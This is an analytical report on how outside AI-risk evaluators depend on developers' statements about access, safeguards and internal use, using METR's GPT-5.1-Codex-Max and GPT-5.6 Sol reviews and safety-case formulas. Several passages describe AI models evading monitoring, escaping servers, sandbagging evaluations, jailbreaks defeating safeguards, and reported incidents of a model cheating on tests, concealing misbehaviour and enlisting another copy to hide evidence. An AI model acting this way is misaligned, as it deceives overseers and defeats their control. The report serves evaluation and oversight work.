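# Developer statements about deployment and safeguards in outside evaluations of AI risk

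## What do outside evaluators judge, and what must they take from the developer?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Before releasing a new model, these companies often let an outside evaluator, an organisation other than the developer, test it or review the developer's own account of the model's risks.

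Some evaluators report only test results. Others also draw a risk conclusion, a judgement of how likely or how serious some harm is, which test results alone seldom support. For example, the danger from a model that can write attack software also depends on who will have it, with which tools, and what will keep them from misusing it. Before release, an evaluator can measure the model's skill, but it must rely mostly on the developer's statements for the other facts.

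A deployment premise is a statement about access, use or safeguards that an evaluator assumes is true in reaching a conclusion about risk. It is a critical premise if the conclusion would change were the statement false. Suppose an evaluator rates the risk of cyberattacks as low because only a few dozen vetted security teams will get the model. The restriction to those teams is a critical premise. The evaluator may also have assumed that the teams will use the model through a web page rather than a desktop program, but the conclusion would probably still hold if that were wrong.

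### Who tests, and in what order

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR carried out twelve of them in partnership with a developer and the other three, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, without company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free usage.

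Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier models. It tests models before and after deployment, according to the UK government. Developers take part voluntarily, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended that arrangement without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

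The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, so the public can no longer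 see the assumptions behind its judgements.

Specialist firms do narrower work. Irregular, a security company, tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry benchmark (a standardised test) that Scale AI built with CAISSI and has run on about 30 frontier models.

Outside evaluators usually get access to a model, test it, and write up their results before release. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw written reasoning, a guide for setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Those answers are OpenAI's own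 statements, and METR received them along with the model it was going to test.

METR then ran its software tasks and wrote a summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. METR says that both sides understood the approval as a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore said that the public should not rely on the exercise as robust formal oversight.

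Sometimes the result of an outside evaluation appears as a passage in the developer's system card instead of in a separate report. A system card describes the developer's tests of a model before release and gives the developer's own view of the risks. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of how much the models speed up research inside the company. Readers learn from this that METR and Anthropic agree, but they learn very little about what METR had to assume to reach its findings.

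A developer may stage a release, giving access first to a limited group and later to more users. The developer also chooses which evaluators get access before that first group. Anthropic withheld early access to Mythos 5.1 from AISI but gave it to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had withheld early access to a model from AISI.

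In another form of outside evaluation, the developer writes its own risk report and the outsider judges the argument, and may run no new tests. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review. The evidence in such reviews goes well beyond test scores. For a pilot in 2025, METR counted "information about safeguards deployed" among the material that Anthropic cited. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a later Anthropic report on automated research relied heavily on internal monitoring and on a survey of how staff used the models, neither of which was public. These reviewers depend on the developer's description of its own practice even more than testers do.

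### From a score to a judgement of risk

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, contains at least three evaluation results, which need different kinds of support.

The harm here is an AI takeover, in which people lose control to AI systems. METR used two threat models instead of trying to estimate the probability of a takeover directly. A threat model is a specified route from a model's capabilities to a harm, including who or what causes the harm. In the first, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the faster progress creates or worsens other dangers. In the second, called "rogue replication", AI systems gain and defend the resources to run independently of humans. The first threat model is enough to show the levels.

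The most basic result is the test score. METR had AI agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which it had estimates of how long a human expert needs. It then fitted a curve relating the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This figure measures performance on those tasks under those conditions, not the risk of an AI takeover.

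The next level above the score is a capability finding, a claim about what the model, or its near successors, could do outside the test. METR found it unlikely that agents on the existing trend would speed up AI research more than tenfold in the next six months. It projected that trend forward and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It also argued from experience that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and that a tenfold speed-up would need engineering work to run almost without human review. METR's reason was that checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas.

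METR drew a still broader conclusion about risk, judging the overall risk of takeover from on-trend OpenAI agents over those six months to be "very low". That judgment relied on a similar finding about rogue replication, an assumption that no breakthrough would break the trend, and assertions from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified. Some of these assertions were about how OpenAI used the model internally, and METR could not have confirmed any of them by running more coding tasks.

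The levels can also diverge, which is a good reason to keep them separate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon was about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Hacking scores have a similar weakness, because a test with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do, according to an AISI briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

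A risk conclusion can also change while the capability finding stays on trend. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of recent incidents.

### Why the timing matters

An evaluator who works before release gets access to a model, usually through a programming interface. The public will get the model within a deployment scope, which defines who can use it, through which product, and with which tools and permissions. The developer also adds safeguards, which lower the risk without removing the capability, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, vetting of users, or monitoring of their activity. During the test, there are no final users to observe yet, the product may be unfinished, and the developer may still be adjusting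 the classifier.

Evaluators often don't want the safeguards in place. NIST explained that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced safeguards or none, so that it can evaluate dangerous capabilities thoroughly. This is a sensible way to learn what a model can do when nothing stops it, but the tested model then differs by design from the one most people will use. Relating the results to that model requires some statement about its safeguards.

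Developers can also release one model with different safeguards for different users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. An evaluator could not learn from testing the underlying model who would get which configuration, because Anthropic decided that.

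Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, poses a different problem. It may begin well before the public has access, so there is something to inspect, but an outside evaluator can't observe it directly. In its projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR shifted the model's score 60 days into the past to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had been running similarly capable models internally before the release. This was a cautious guess at a date that OpenAI could have looked up.

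Evaluators find it harder to substitute assumptions for some facts about what happens inside a company. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that future models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring, and called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because validation requires deep access to internal systems. Developers do sometimes give outsiders such access. METR announced in March 2026 that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. An outsider can therefore check a claim about internal use if the company allows it, but no amount of access would let an outsider inspect future customers.

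### Past facts, present facts and plans

Developers make different kinds of statements to evaluators, and each kind can fail in a different way. Some statements are about the past, mainly about training. For example, OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had faced no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. Later events cannot change whether that statement was true when OpenAI made it.

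Other statements describe the present. OpenAI also told METR that it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Such a statement applies only as of the date it was made, even if it doesn't mention one. It could be accurate in November and wrong by January if a team at the company had given the model more freedom in the meantime.

Some developer statements are plans. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the model for any general-purpose chat application and would not deploy it in one. This plan came directly after, and supported, OpenAI's remark that tests in a chat setting did not reflect the real-world risk of a coding model. The card also described the model as shipping with the biology safeguards that OpenAI used for GPT-5. That sentence is in the present tense, but a reader who relies on it for the following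 six months is treating it as a plan to keep those safeguards on.

Statements about training raise separate questions, mostly about whether a test can mislead. This report covers the other two kinds of statement: facts about current use, and plans for access and safeguards.

A developer can state a plan sincerely and still not follow it. A company may intend to limit a model to a few partners, then find that thousands of customers want it. Engineers may loosen a classifier that looked fine in testing because it blocks too many harmless requests. Plans can also become more cautious, as when a company delays a release or adds a safeguard it had not promised. Since a premise can fail without bad faith, it is usually more useful to ask first whether the premise was critical than whether the developer lied.

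An evaluator can prepare for this by writing down what it expects and what it will do if that doesn't happen. METR did so on a small scale in its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. The public version of Anthropic's report did not yet match the later draft that METR had read, and METR expected Anthropic to update it to match. METR said it would publish an updated review if the new version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

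## How does a statement about access or safeguards change a risk conclusion?

A rough formula shows how much a deployment premise can matter. Suppose the harm is misuse, meaning that someone uses a model to help carry out an attack. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is then

N × a × (1 − b) × u

N is the number of people with access to the model, and a is the share of them who attempt the harm in a year. Safeguards stop a share b of those attempts, so 1 − b is the share that gets through. The uplift, u, is the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success. If an attacker would succeed 1% of the time without the model and 3% with it, u is 0.02.

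An evaluator can learn something about u by testing the model, and something about b if the developer also supplies the safeguards. N comes from the developer's release plans, as does part of a, because the developer decides who gets access.

In a hypothetical case, a developer could either give a model to 5,000 people without safeguards or release it to 50 million people with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts at misuse.

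| | Limited access | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| People with access (N) | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Share who attempt the harm each year (a) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts per year | 0.05 | 500 |
| Share that safeguards stop (b) | 0 | 95% |
| Attempts per year that get through | 0.05 | 25 |
| Uplift (u) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Extra successes per year | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Limited access leads to one extra success per thousand years, and public release leads to one every two years, 500 times as many. The model is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who tested only its capabilities would get the same scores.

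To keep the public release at 0.001, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99% of attempts, letting through one in 10,000 rather than the one in 20 that gets through when they stop 95%. That would be hard to demonstrate. If testers made 30,000 independent attempts and every one failed, they could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below one in 10,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that works once will often work again, so 30,000 failures would be weaker evidence than that.

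### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but attackers differ. In the public release, the 25 attempts that get through probably come from the more persistent or skilled attackers. If the model raises those attackers' chance of success by 0.1 instead of 0.02, the expected number of extra successes is 2.5 per year, even if the average uplift across all 500 attempts is still 0.02. The formula can also overestimate the number of extra successes, since skilled attackers may have needed little help.

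The terms also affect each other. Strong safeguards may discourage people from trying, so a higher b can lower a. A well-publicised jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse) lets more attempts through and may also lead more people to try.

Vetting changes a directly. If only one in a million of the 5,000 approved users would attempt the harm, the limited release adds 0.0001 successes per year, a tenth of the earlier figure. But vetting might not lower a that far. People who want a model without safeguards have a reason to apply for the programme, so careless vetting could leave approved users with a higher a than the general public. N can also be wrong if approved users share their accounts or lose control of them.

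Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a more realistic calculation, in which safeguards cost an attacker time instead of simply stopping a fixed share of attempts. Several of the authors work at AISI. They consider novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and count an effort as an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. In slightly simplified notation, the extra expected damage is

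A × D × [∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt − ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt]

A is the number of attempts per year, which corresponds to N × a above, and D is the damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The chance of success after time t is p₁(t) with the safeguarded model and p₀(t) with no model at all. (The paper prints the curve for a model without safeguards in place of p₀, apparently by mistake, since its definitions call for the curve with no model.)

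The developer calculates p₁ from the chance of success with an unprotected model and the delay that safeguards add. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q of them per day would need r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, where E(r) is the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards. The developer estimates E(r) by paying people, called a red team, to try to defeat the safeguards and timing them.

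This makes b more concrete. Suppose an attack takes ten weeks with an unprotected model and getting around the safeguards adds thirty. If only one attacker in twenty would persist for forty weeks, the safeguards stop about 95% of attempts without making any of them impossible.

This calculation doesn't include the number of users. Experts estimate A directly, and it stays fixed over the year. An evaluator who used the method for a limited release would therefore have to make sure the experts had that release in mind. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though all can be made conservative, and they call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. I think numbers like these can't support a much stronger claim.

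In another simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level because attackers still needed time to finish their attempts. A developer that noticed the jailbreak within a month could restrict access before then. If an attack took only a few days, harm would follow the safeguard failure much sooner.

### Three arguments for safety

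A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be to keep the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The arguments are the reasons for concluding from the evidence that the system meets the objective.

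Premises about deployment belong mostly in the risk conclusion's scope of applicability, the set of models and conditions it is meant to cover. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the safeguards and who will have access, and to state which changes, such as wider access, would require an updated safety case.

Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The methods for making them for AI are also unsettled, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, sets out to rethink the existing approaches using techniques from older safety-critical industries. But writing even an imperfect safety case requires stating what has to be true for its conclusion to hold, which is useful for an outside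 evaluator whose report is much less formal.

The three arguments that matter most for misuse are that the model lacks the capability (low u), that safeguards prevent the harm (high b), and that only trustworthy people have access (low N or low a).

**The model lacks the capability.** This is an inability argument, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines strictly as a claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction and published it for anyone to download. If the uplift u is close to zero, access hardly matters. With an uplift of one in a million, releasing the model to 50 million people with no safeguards would lead to 0.0005 extra successes per year, half the figure for the limited release in the first example.

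In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show what such an argument needs for cyberattacks. In one of their threat models, a technical non-expert uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The evaluator picks test tasks that represent this work and checks whether the AI model enables the non-expert to perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The argument works only if the tasks resemble the real work and the evaluator has drawn out the AI model's full ability (known as elicitation).

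Later elicitation can invalidate this argument even if the model's release doesn't change. Better prompts, a web browser, extra training or software that lets the model act as an agent can greatly improve its performance. If new tools raised u from one in a million to 0.002, the same unprotected public release would lead to one extra success per year instead of 0.0005. The evaluator's score would still be accurate for the original test, but it would no longer support the conclusion.

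One defence is a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, a moderate improvement in tools probably won't make it dangerous. Another is to watch for new tools and withdraw the model if they make it too capable. Clymer and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that this works only if the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are secure. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. So an inability argument with a thin margin depends on how the developer releases the model, even though it is supposed to hold without restrictions.

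The cyber template similarly relies on monitoring after release and on an emergency procedure for taking the model offline, because evaluators can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

**Safeguards prevent the harm.** This argument accepts that the model is capable but claims that misuse is too difficult in practice. In their misuse paper, Clymer and colleagues state its premises. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask for, and the red team must be better at evading safeguards than the novices it stands in for. The tested safeguards must also be no stronger than those in the released product. In their example, the two sets of safeguards differ only in how often the developer patches newly found jailbreaks,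 and they argue that this difference is harmless.

Another premise is that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as the model is available. The example supports this with the developer's own procedures and with a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Neither is evidence about whether the developer might loosen them for commercial reasons. This is a weak point in the argument, because a red team could test the safeguards well for months without learning whether the developer will keep them.

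**Only trustworthy people have access.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes a version of this argument called "Trust-based Access". As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the claim is that the people who get the model won't use it in a way that creates a risk of severe harm under OpenAI's threat model. This holds only if the vetting works, approved users don't share their access, the group stays roughly as small and trustworthy as the evaluator assumed, and the weights stay secure.

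A period without attempts after release is weak evidence that the vetting worked. In the invented example, the 5,000 users together make an average of 0.05 attempts per year. If the vetting were ten times worse than the developer believed, they would make an average of 0.5, and the most likely number in the first year would still be zero.

One release can need more than one argument. The natural case for Claude Fable 5 relied on its extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards, so the natural case for it relied on who the trusted partners were. Evidence that the classifiers worked well would not have strengthened the case for Mythos 5.

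A rise in u also weakens the arguments from safeguards and from access, because u multiplies whatever risk remains. But neither argument depends on u being near zero, so the conclusion may survive a modest rise if the original estimate left enough margin.

### When the model itself causes the harm

The number of users matters less if the worry is that a model will act against its developer's wishes, for example by copying itself off the company's servers. A single copy inside the company could do this. The important premises about deployment are then what the model can access, what it can do without approval, and who or what is monitoring it.

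In the 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues divide this risk into two parts. One is the chance that a model makes at least one competent attempt at a catastrophe. The other is the chance that, if it does, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If s is the chance that a given attempt succeeds and c is the chance that the developer catches it, the second part is

s / (s + c)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught. The chance that the model succeeds before it is caught is then about 0.2%. If the company cuts back its monitoring and catches only 1% of attempts, that chance rises to about 9%. It also rises to about 9% if the monitoring stays the same but a team gives the model new permissions that raise its chance of success per attempt to 5%. The two changes have the same effect because the result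 depends only on the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of being caught, and each change raises that ratio fifty-fold.

The formula assumes that after the first clear attempt, the company withdraws all its AI systems until it has a newly approved safety case. If the company fixed one bug and carried on, the model would get further chances. The formula also treats attempts as independent, although a model might learn about the monitoring from attempts that nobody noticed. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

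The number of copies of a model can also matter. If many copies misbehave at once, one may succeed before the developer can react to the others. A premise about how widely a company uses a model internally may therefore be as important as one about the model's permissions.

The three arguments carry over with some changes. The inability argument is that a model that can't plan or carry out an escape is safe whatever its permissions. Monitoring replaces safeguards in the second argument, and limits on tools and permissions replace restricted access in the third. OpenAI's assurance to METR about human oversight of security-critical functions concerned both permissions and monitoring, so it applies to both s and c.

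Clymer and colleagues also describe a trustworthiness argument, which holds that a model could cause harm but reliably won't. This argument depends less on restrictions, but it still requires that situations in deployment resemble the ones in which the evaluator tested the model.

### How to find the critical premises

Evaluators can find critical premises by negating each one in turn and checking whether the risk conclusion changes. The idea comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans.

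If the evaluator in the limited-release example calls the risk "low" below 0.01 extra successes per year, the estimate of 0.001 leaves room for a tenfold error. The conclusion still holds if the developer admits 6,000 people instead of 5,000. It no longer holds if the developer admits more than 50,000, if more than one user in 10,000 attempts the harm, or if the uplift is above 0.2.

"Negate the premise" is too vague when the premise is a number. The premise that 5,000 people will have access is false if 5,001 do, but that difference doesn't matter. The evaluator has to consider a realistic alternative. For access, this is often a public release, since developers sometimes widen access after an evaluation. A public release would multiply N, the number of people with access, by 10,000. This far exceeds the tenfold margin, so the limit on access is a critical premise.

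However, testing premises one at a time can miss the effect of several failing together. Suppose the developer limits access to 5,000 people and also has safeguards that stop 99.99% of attempts. If either measure fails, the other keeps the figure at 0.001 extra successes per year, so neither premise looks critical. If both fail, there are ten extra successes per year, a thousand times the evaluator's threshold.

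Such double failures are most worrying when they have a common cause. A thief who published the model's weights would remove the access limit and the safeguards at once. When a single event could make several premises false, it makes sense to negate them together and to treat the group as critical.

A critical premise may still be very unlikely to fail. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar distinguishes "load-bearing" assumptions, on which a plan's success most depends, from "vulnerable" ones, which future events could overturn. His example is a dinner for two. The other person's availability is load-bearing whether the dinner is a first date or a spouse's birthday, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date. A developer's plan to keep a model within a small group might likewise be a safe assumption for a month but a doubtful one over a year, so the evaluator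 needs to say what period the conclusion covers.

The test also works only on premises that somebody has noticed. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. An evaluator could just as easily assume that a model will stay on the developer's servers, or that nobody will connect it to new tools. Dewar recommends that planners show other people their full list of load-bearing assumptions, because a newcomer will often spot an obvious omission. For an AI evaluation, the developer's staff would be good people to ask, since they know which of their plans are likely to change.

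## What have published evaluations assumed about deployment?

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table that lists METR's key assumptions alongside summaries of OpenAI's matching statements. METR noted that it had not independently verified the statements and had assumed they were true.

Most of the table is about training and testing, for example whether OpenAI had suppressed any of the model's abilities. The only one of the five assumptions directly about deployment is that the model had no "unexpectedly easy opportunities" to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. In support, OpenAI stated that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation functions, and that it did not let the model access or perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

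OpenAI also told METR that it had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. If that was false, METR may have tested a weaker agent than the one already in use inside OpenAI. METR did try Codex, OpenAI's own software for running the model as a coding agent, and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, much worse than with METR's usual setup. This is some evidence that METR's setup was good, but METR couldn't test tools it didn't know about.

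### What the assurances were for

METR used the two statements about internal use to assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could tamper with evidence, not whether it could sabotage OpenAI more broadly. It had assessed "lab sabotage" for GPT-5 three months earlier, and METR (2025) had just reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the same danger. This time it left out the rest of the topic because it had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

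A model that tampers could corrupt the information people use to judge it. METR compared its own results with benchmark scores from OpenAI. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been running OpenAI's evaluations, it could in principle have lowered its own scores, and METR would have wrongly concluded that the model was on trend. OpenAI's statements therefore only indirectly support METR's findings on its two main threat models (tenfold faster AI research and rogue replication), by helping to show that the evidence about the model's capabilities is genuine.

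METR's conclusion would probably have survived if one of these statements had been false. METR ran its own tasks and used OpenAI's scores only as a cross-check. It also considered the model too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage, and it found no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. However, METR called its evidence against sandbagging weak, and it trusted those transcripts partly because OpenAI had said that it didn't train the model to hide its reasoning. Several false statements together would have weakened the conclusion much more than one. A conclusion about lab sabotage itself would have depended critically on the model's permissions.

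The purpose of the statements also affects how long they had to stay true. METR's conclusion covered the following six months, but OpenAI's statements, which METR received on 10 November 2025, described only the situation at the time. This hardly matters for evidence tampering, because METR had finished collecting its evidence by then. But the statements can't show that humans were still overseeing the model's security work the following spring.

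The published wording is also vague. "Some human oversight" could mean that a person approves every command or skims a log once a week. METR received more detail than it published and considered the table an accurate summary, so OpenAI's full answers may have been more precise.

METR had little time to check OpenAI's answers. It sent its questions on 5 November, got answers to the most critical ones five days later, and gave OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. In between, OpenAI reported a bug that may have affected the results, and METR had to collect new ones. Verifying the answers would have meant inspecting the model's permissions or interviewing staff, which is hard to do in four days.

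### When did OpenAI start using similar models?

METR made another assumption about internal deployment when it projected the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's agents. It resampled its past results many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extended each sample forward from 60 days in the past, then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

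METR's worst-case projection allowed 60 days for internal use before the release. Starting earlier gives the trend more time to run, which raises the projection. METR's earlier work had found that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long term, and every four months more recently. A 60-day head start makes the projected time horizon about 22% longer on the seven-month trend and about 41% longer on the four-month trend. Without it, METR's worst case would have been about 9.5 to 11 hours.

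METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later provided confidential information that allowed "a more confident determination", and METR settled on a 20-hour horizon as its final, conservative upper bound. It believed that even agents with that horizon would fall short of what its two threat models require.

On the four-month trend, the worst case would reach 20 hours if OpenAI's head start were about 130 days instead of 60. This arithmetic is rough, because METR's figure comes from a range of growth rates, but it suggests that an error of a few weeks in the assumed head start wouldn't have mattered, while an error of several months might have. The public has to take METR's word for whether the actual head start was long enough to matter, since METR could not publish what OpenAI told it.

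### What the six-month limit means

METR's finding of "very low" takeover risk covered agents that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. The report offers no judgement on anything OpenAI developed after about May 2026. Even within the six months, METR excluded the possibility of an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

METR had limited its GPT-5 finding differently, to further "incremental development", which it defined as an improvement no greater than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. The finding also applied only if there were no meaningful risk-relevant changes to the models' architecture or affordances. Affordances are what a model can do in its surroundings, for example because of its tools and permissions, so the finding's scope depended on an assumption about deployment. METR relied partly on OpenAI's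 statements about affordances when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5.

METR switched to a calendar limit because a limit based on capability is somewhat circular. It amounts to saying future models will be safe as long as they don't get much more capable. A date is also easier for outsiders to check. But METR did not repeat the condition about affordances when it defined the six-month forecast, so it's less clear whether the finding would still have applied if OpenAI had given its agents much broader permissions in, say, February.

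Later measurements suggest that a short limit was wise. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR gave as a worst case for April 2026, but below 20 hours. The result doesn't refute the projection, which was for OpenAI's models. The figure is also unstable, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's later test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more.

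By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. As scores become less informative, evaluators will have to rely more on other evidence, including what developers tell them.

### How METR's practice changed

METR sometimes reached conclusions without depending on a list of assurances. In February 2025, it thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, mainly because of a general understanding of what frontier models could and couldn't do (METR, 2025). METR's tests and the results OpenAI shared were consistent with this conclusion, but METR did not consider them sufficient by themselves.

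A month earlier, METR had argued in a post in its *Updates* that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing before release is therefore not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. A developer's staff may use a model for months before anyone outside the company tests it, and a test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm during that period.

METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the public GPT-5 report left out some of the checklist's detail and specific language, but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. That may well be so, but anyone who later wants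 to check whether an assurance still holds needs its exact words.

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol did not include OpenAI's questionnaire answers, so readers know that OpenAI gave assurances but not what they were. METR reached two conclusions, both about capability: that the model would not fully automate AI research, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

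METR also drew a more reassuring conclusion about misalignment, and this one did depend on the fact that OpenAI extensively monitored its internal use of AI and had shared incidents with METR. METR had also seen the model cheat and conceal its misbehaviour. METR reasoned that since OpenAI had caught and reported fairly overt misconduct, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

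I doubt that the incidents can support so much.

METR had no way to count the incidents that OpenAI missed, so ten caught incidents could have been ten out of eleven or ten out of a hundred. Power-seeking would also be harder to catch than cheating if the model hid it more carefully. METR recognised part of this problem. It worried that future models could evade the monitoring, partly because of reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

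For both the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports, OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR could publish anything that depended only on access or information that had since become public. Once a model is on sale, that includes most test scores, but it doesn't include private statements about internal use. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the conclusions that relied most on its own assurances.

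Anthropic had a different arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR set out to assess claims about whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds or to assess the model's alignment.

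METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It found moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1 and thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. These tests are relevant to the claim about the model's future use. They can't establish whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research, because that depends on which models the staff had been using and how much those models helped.

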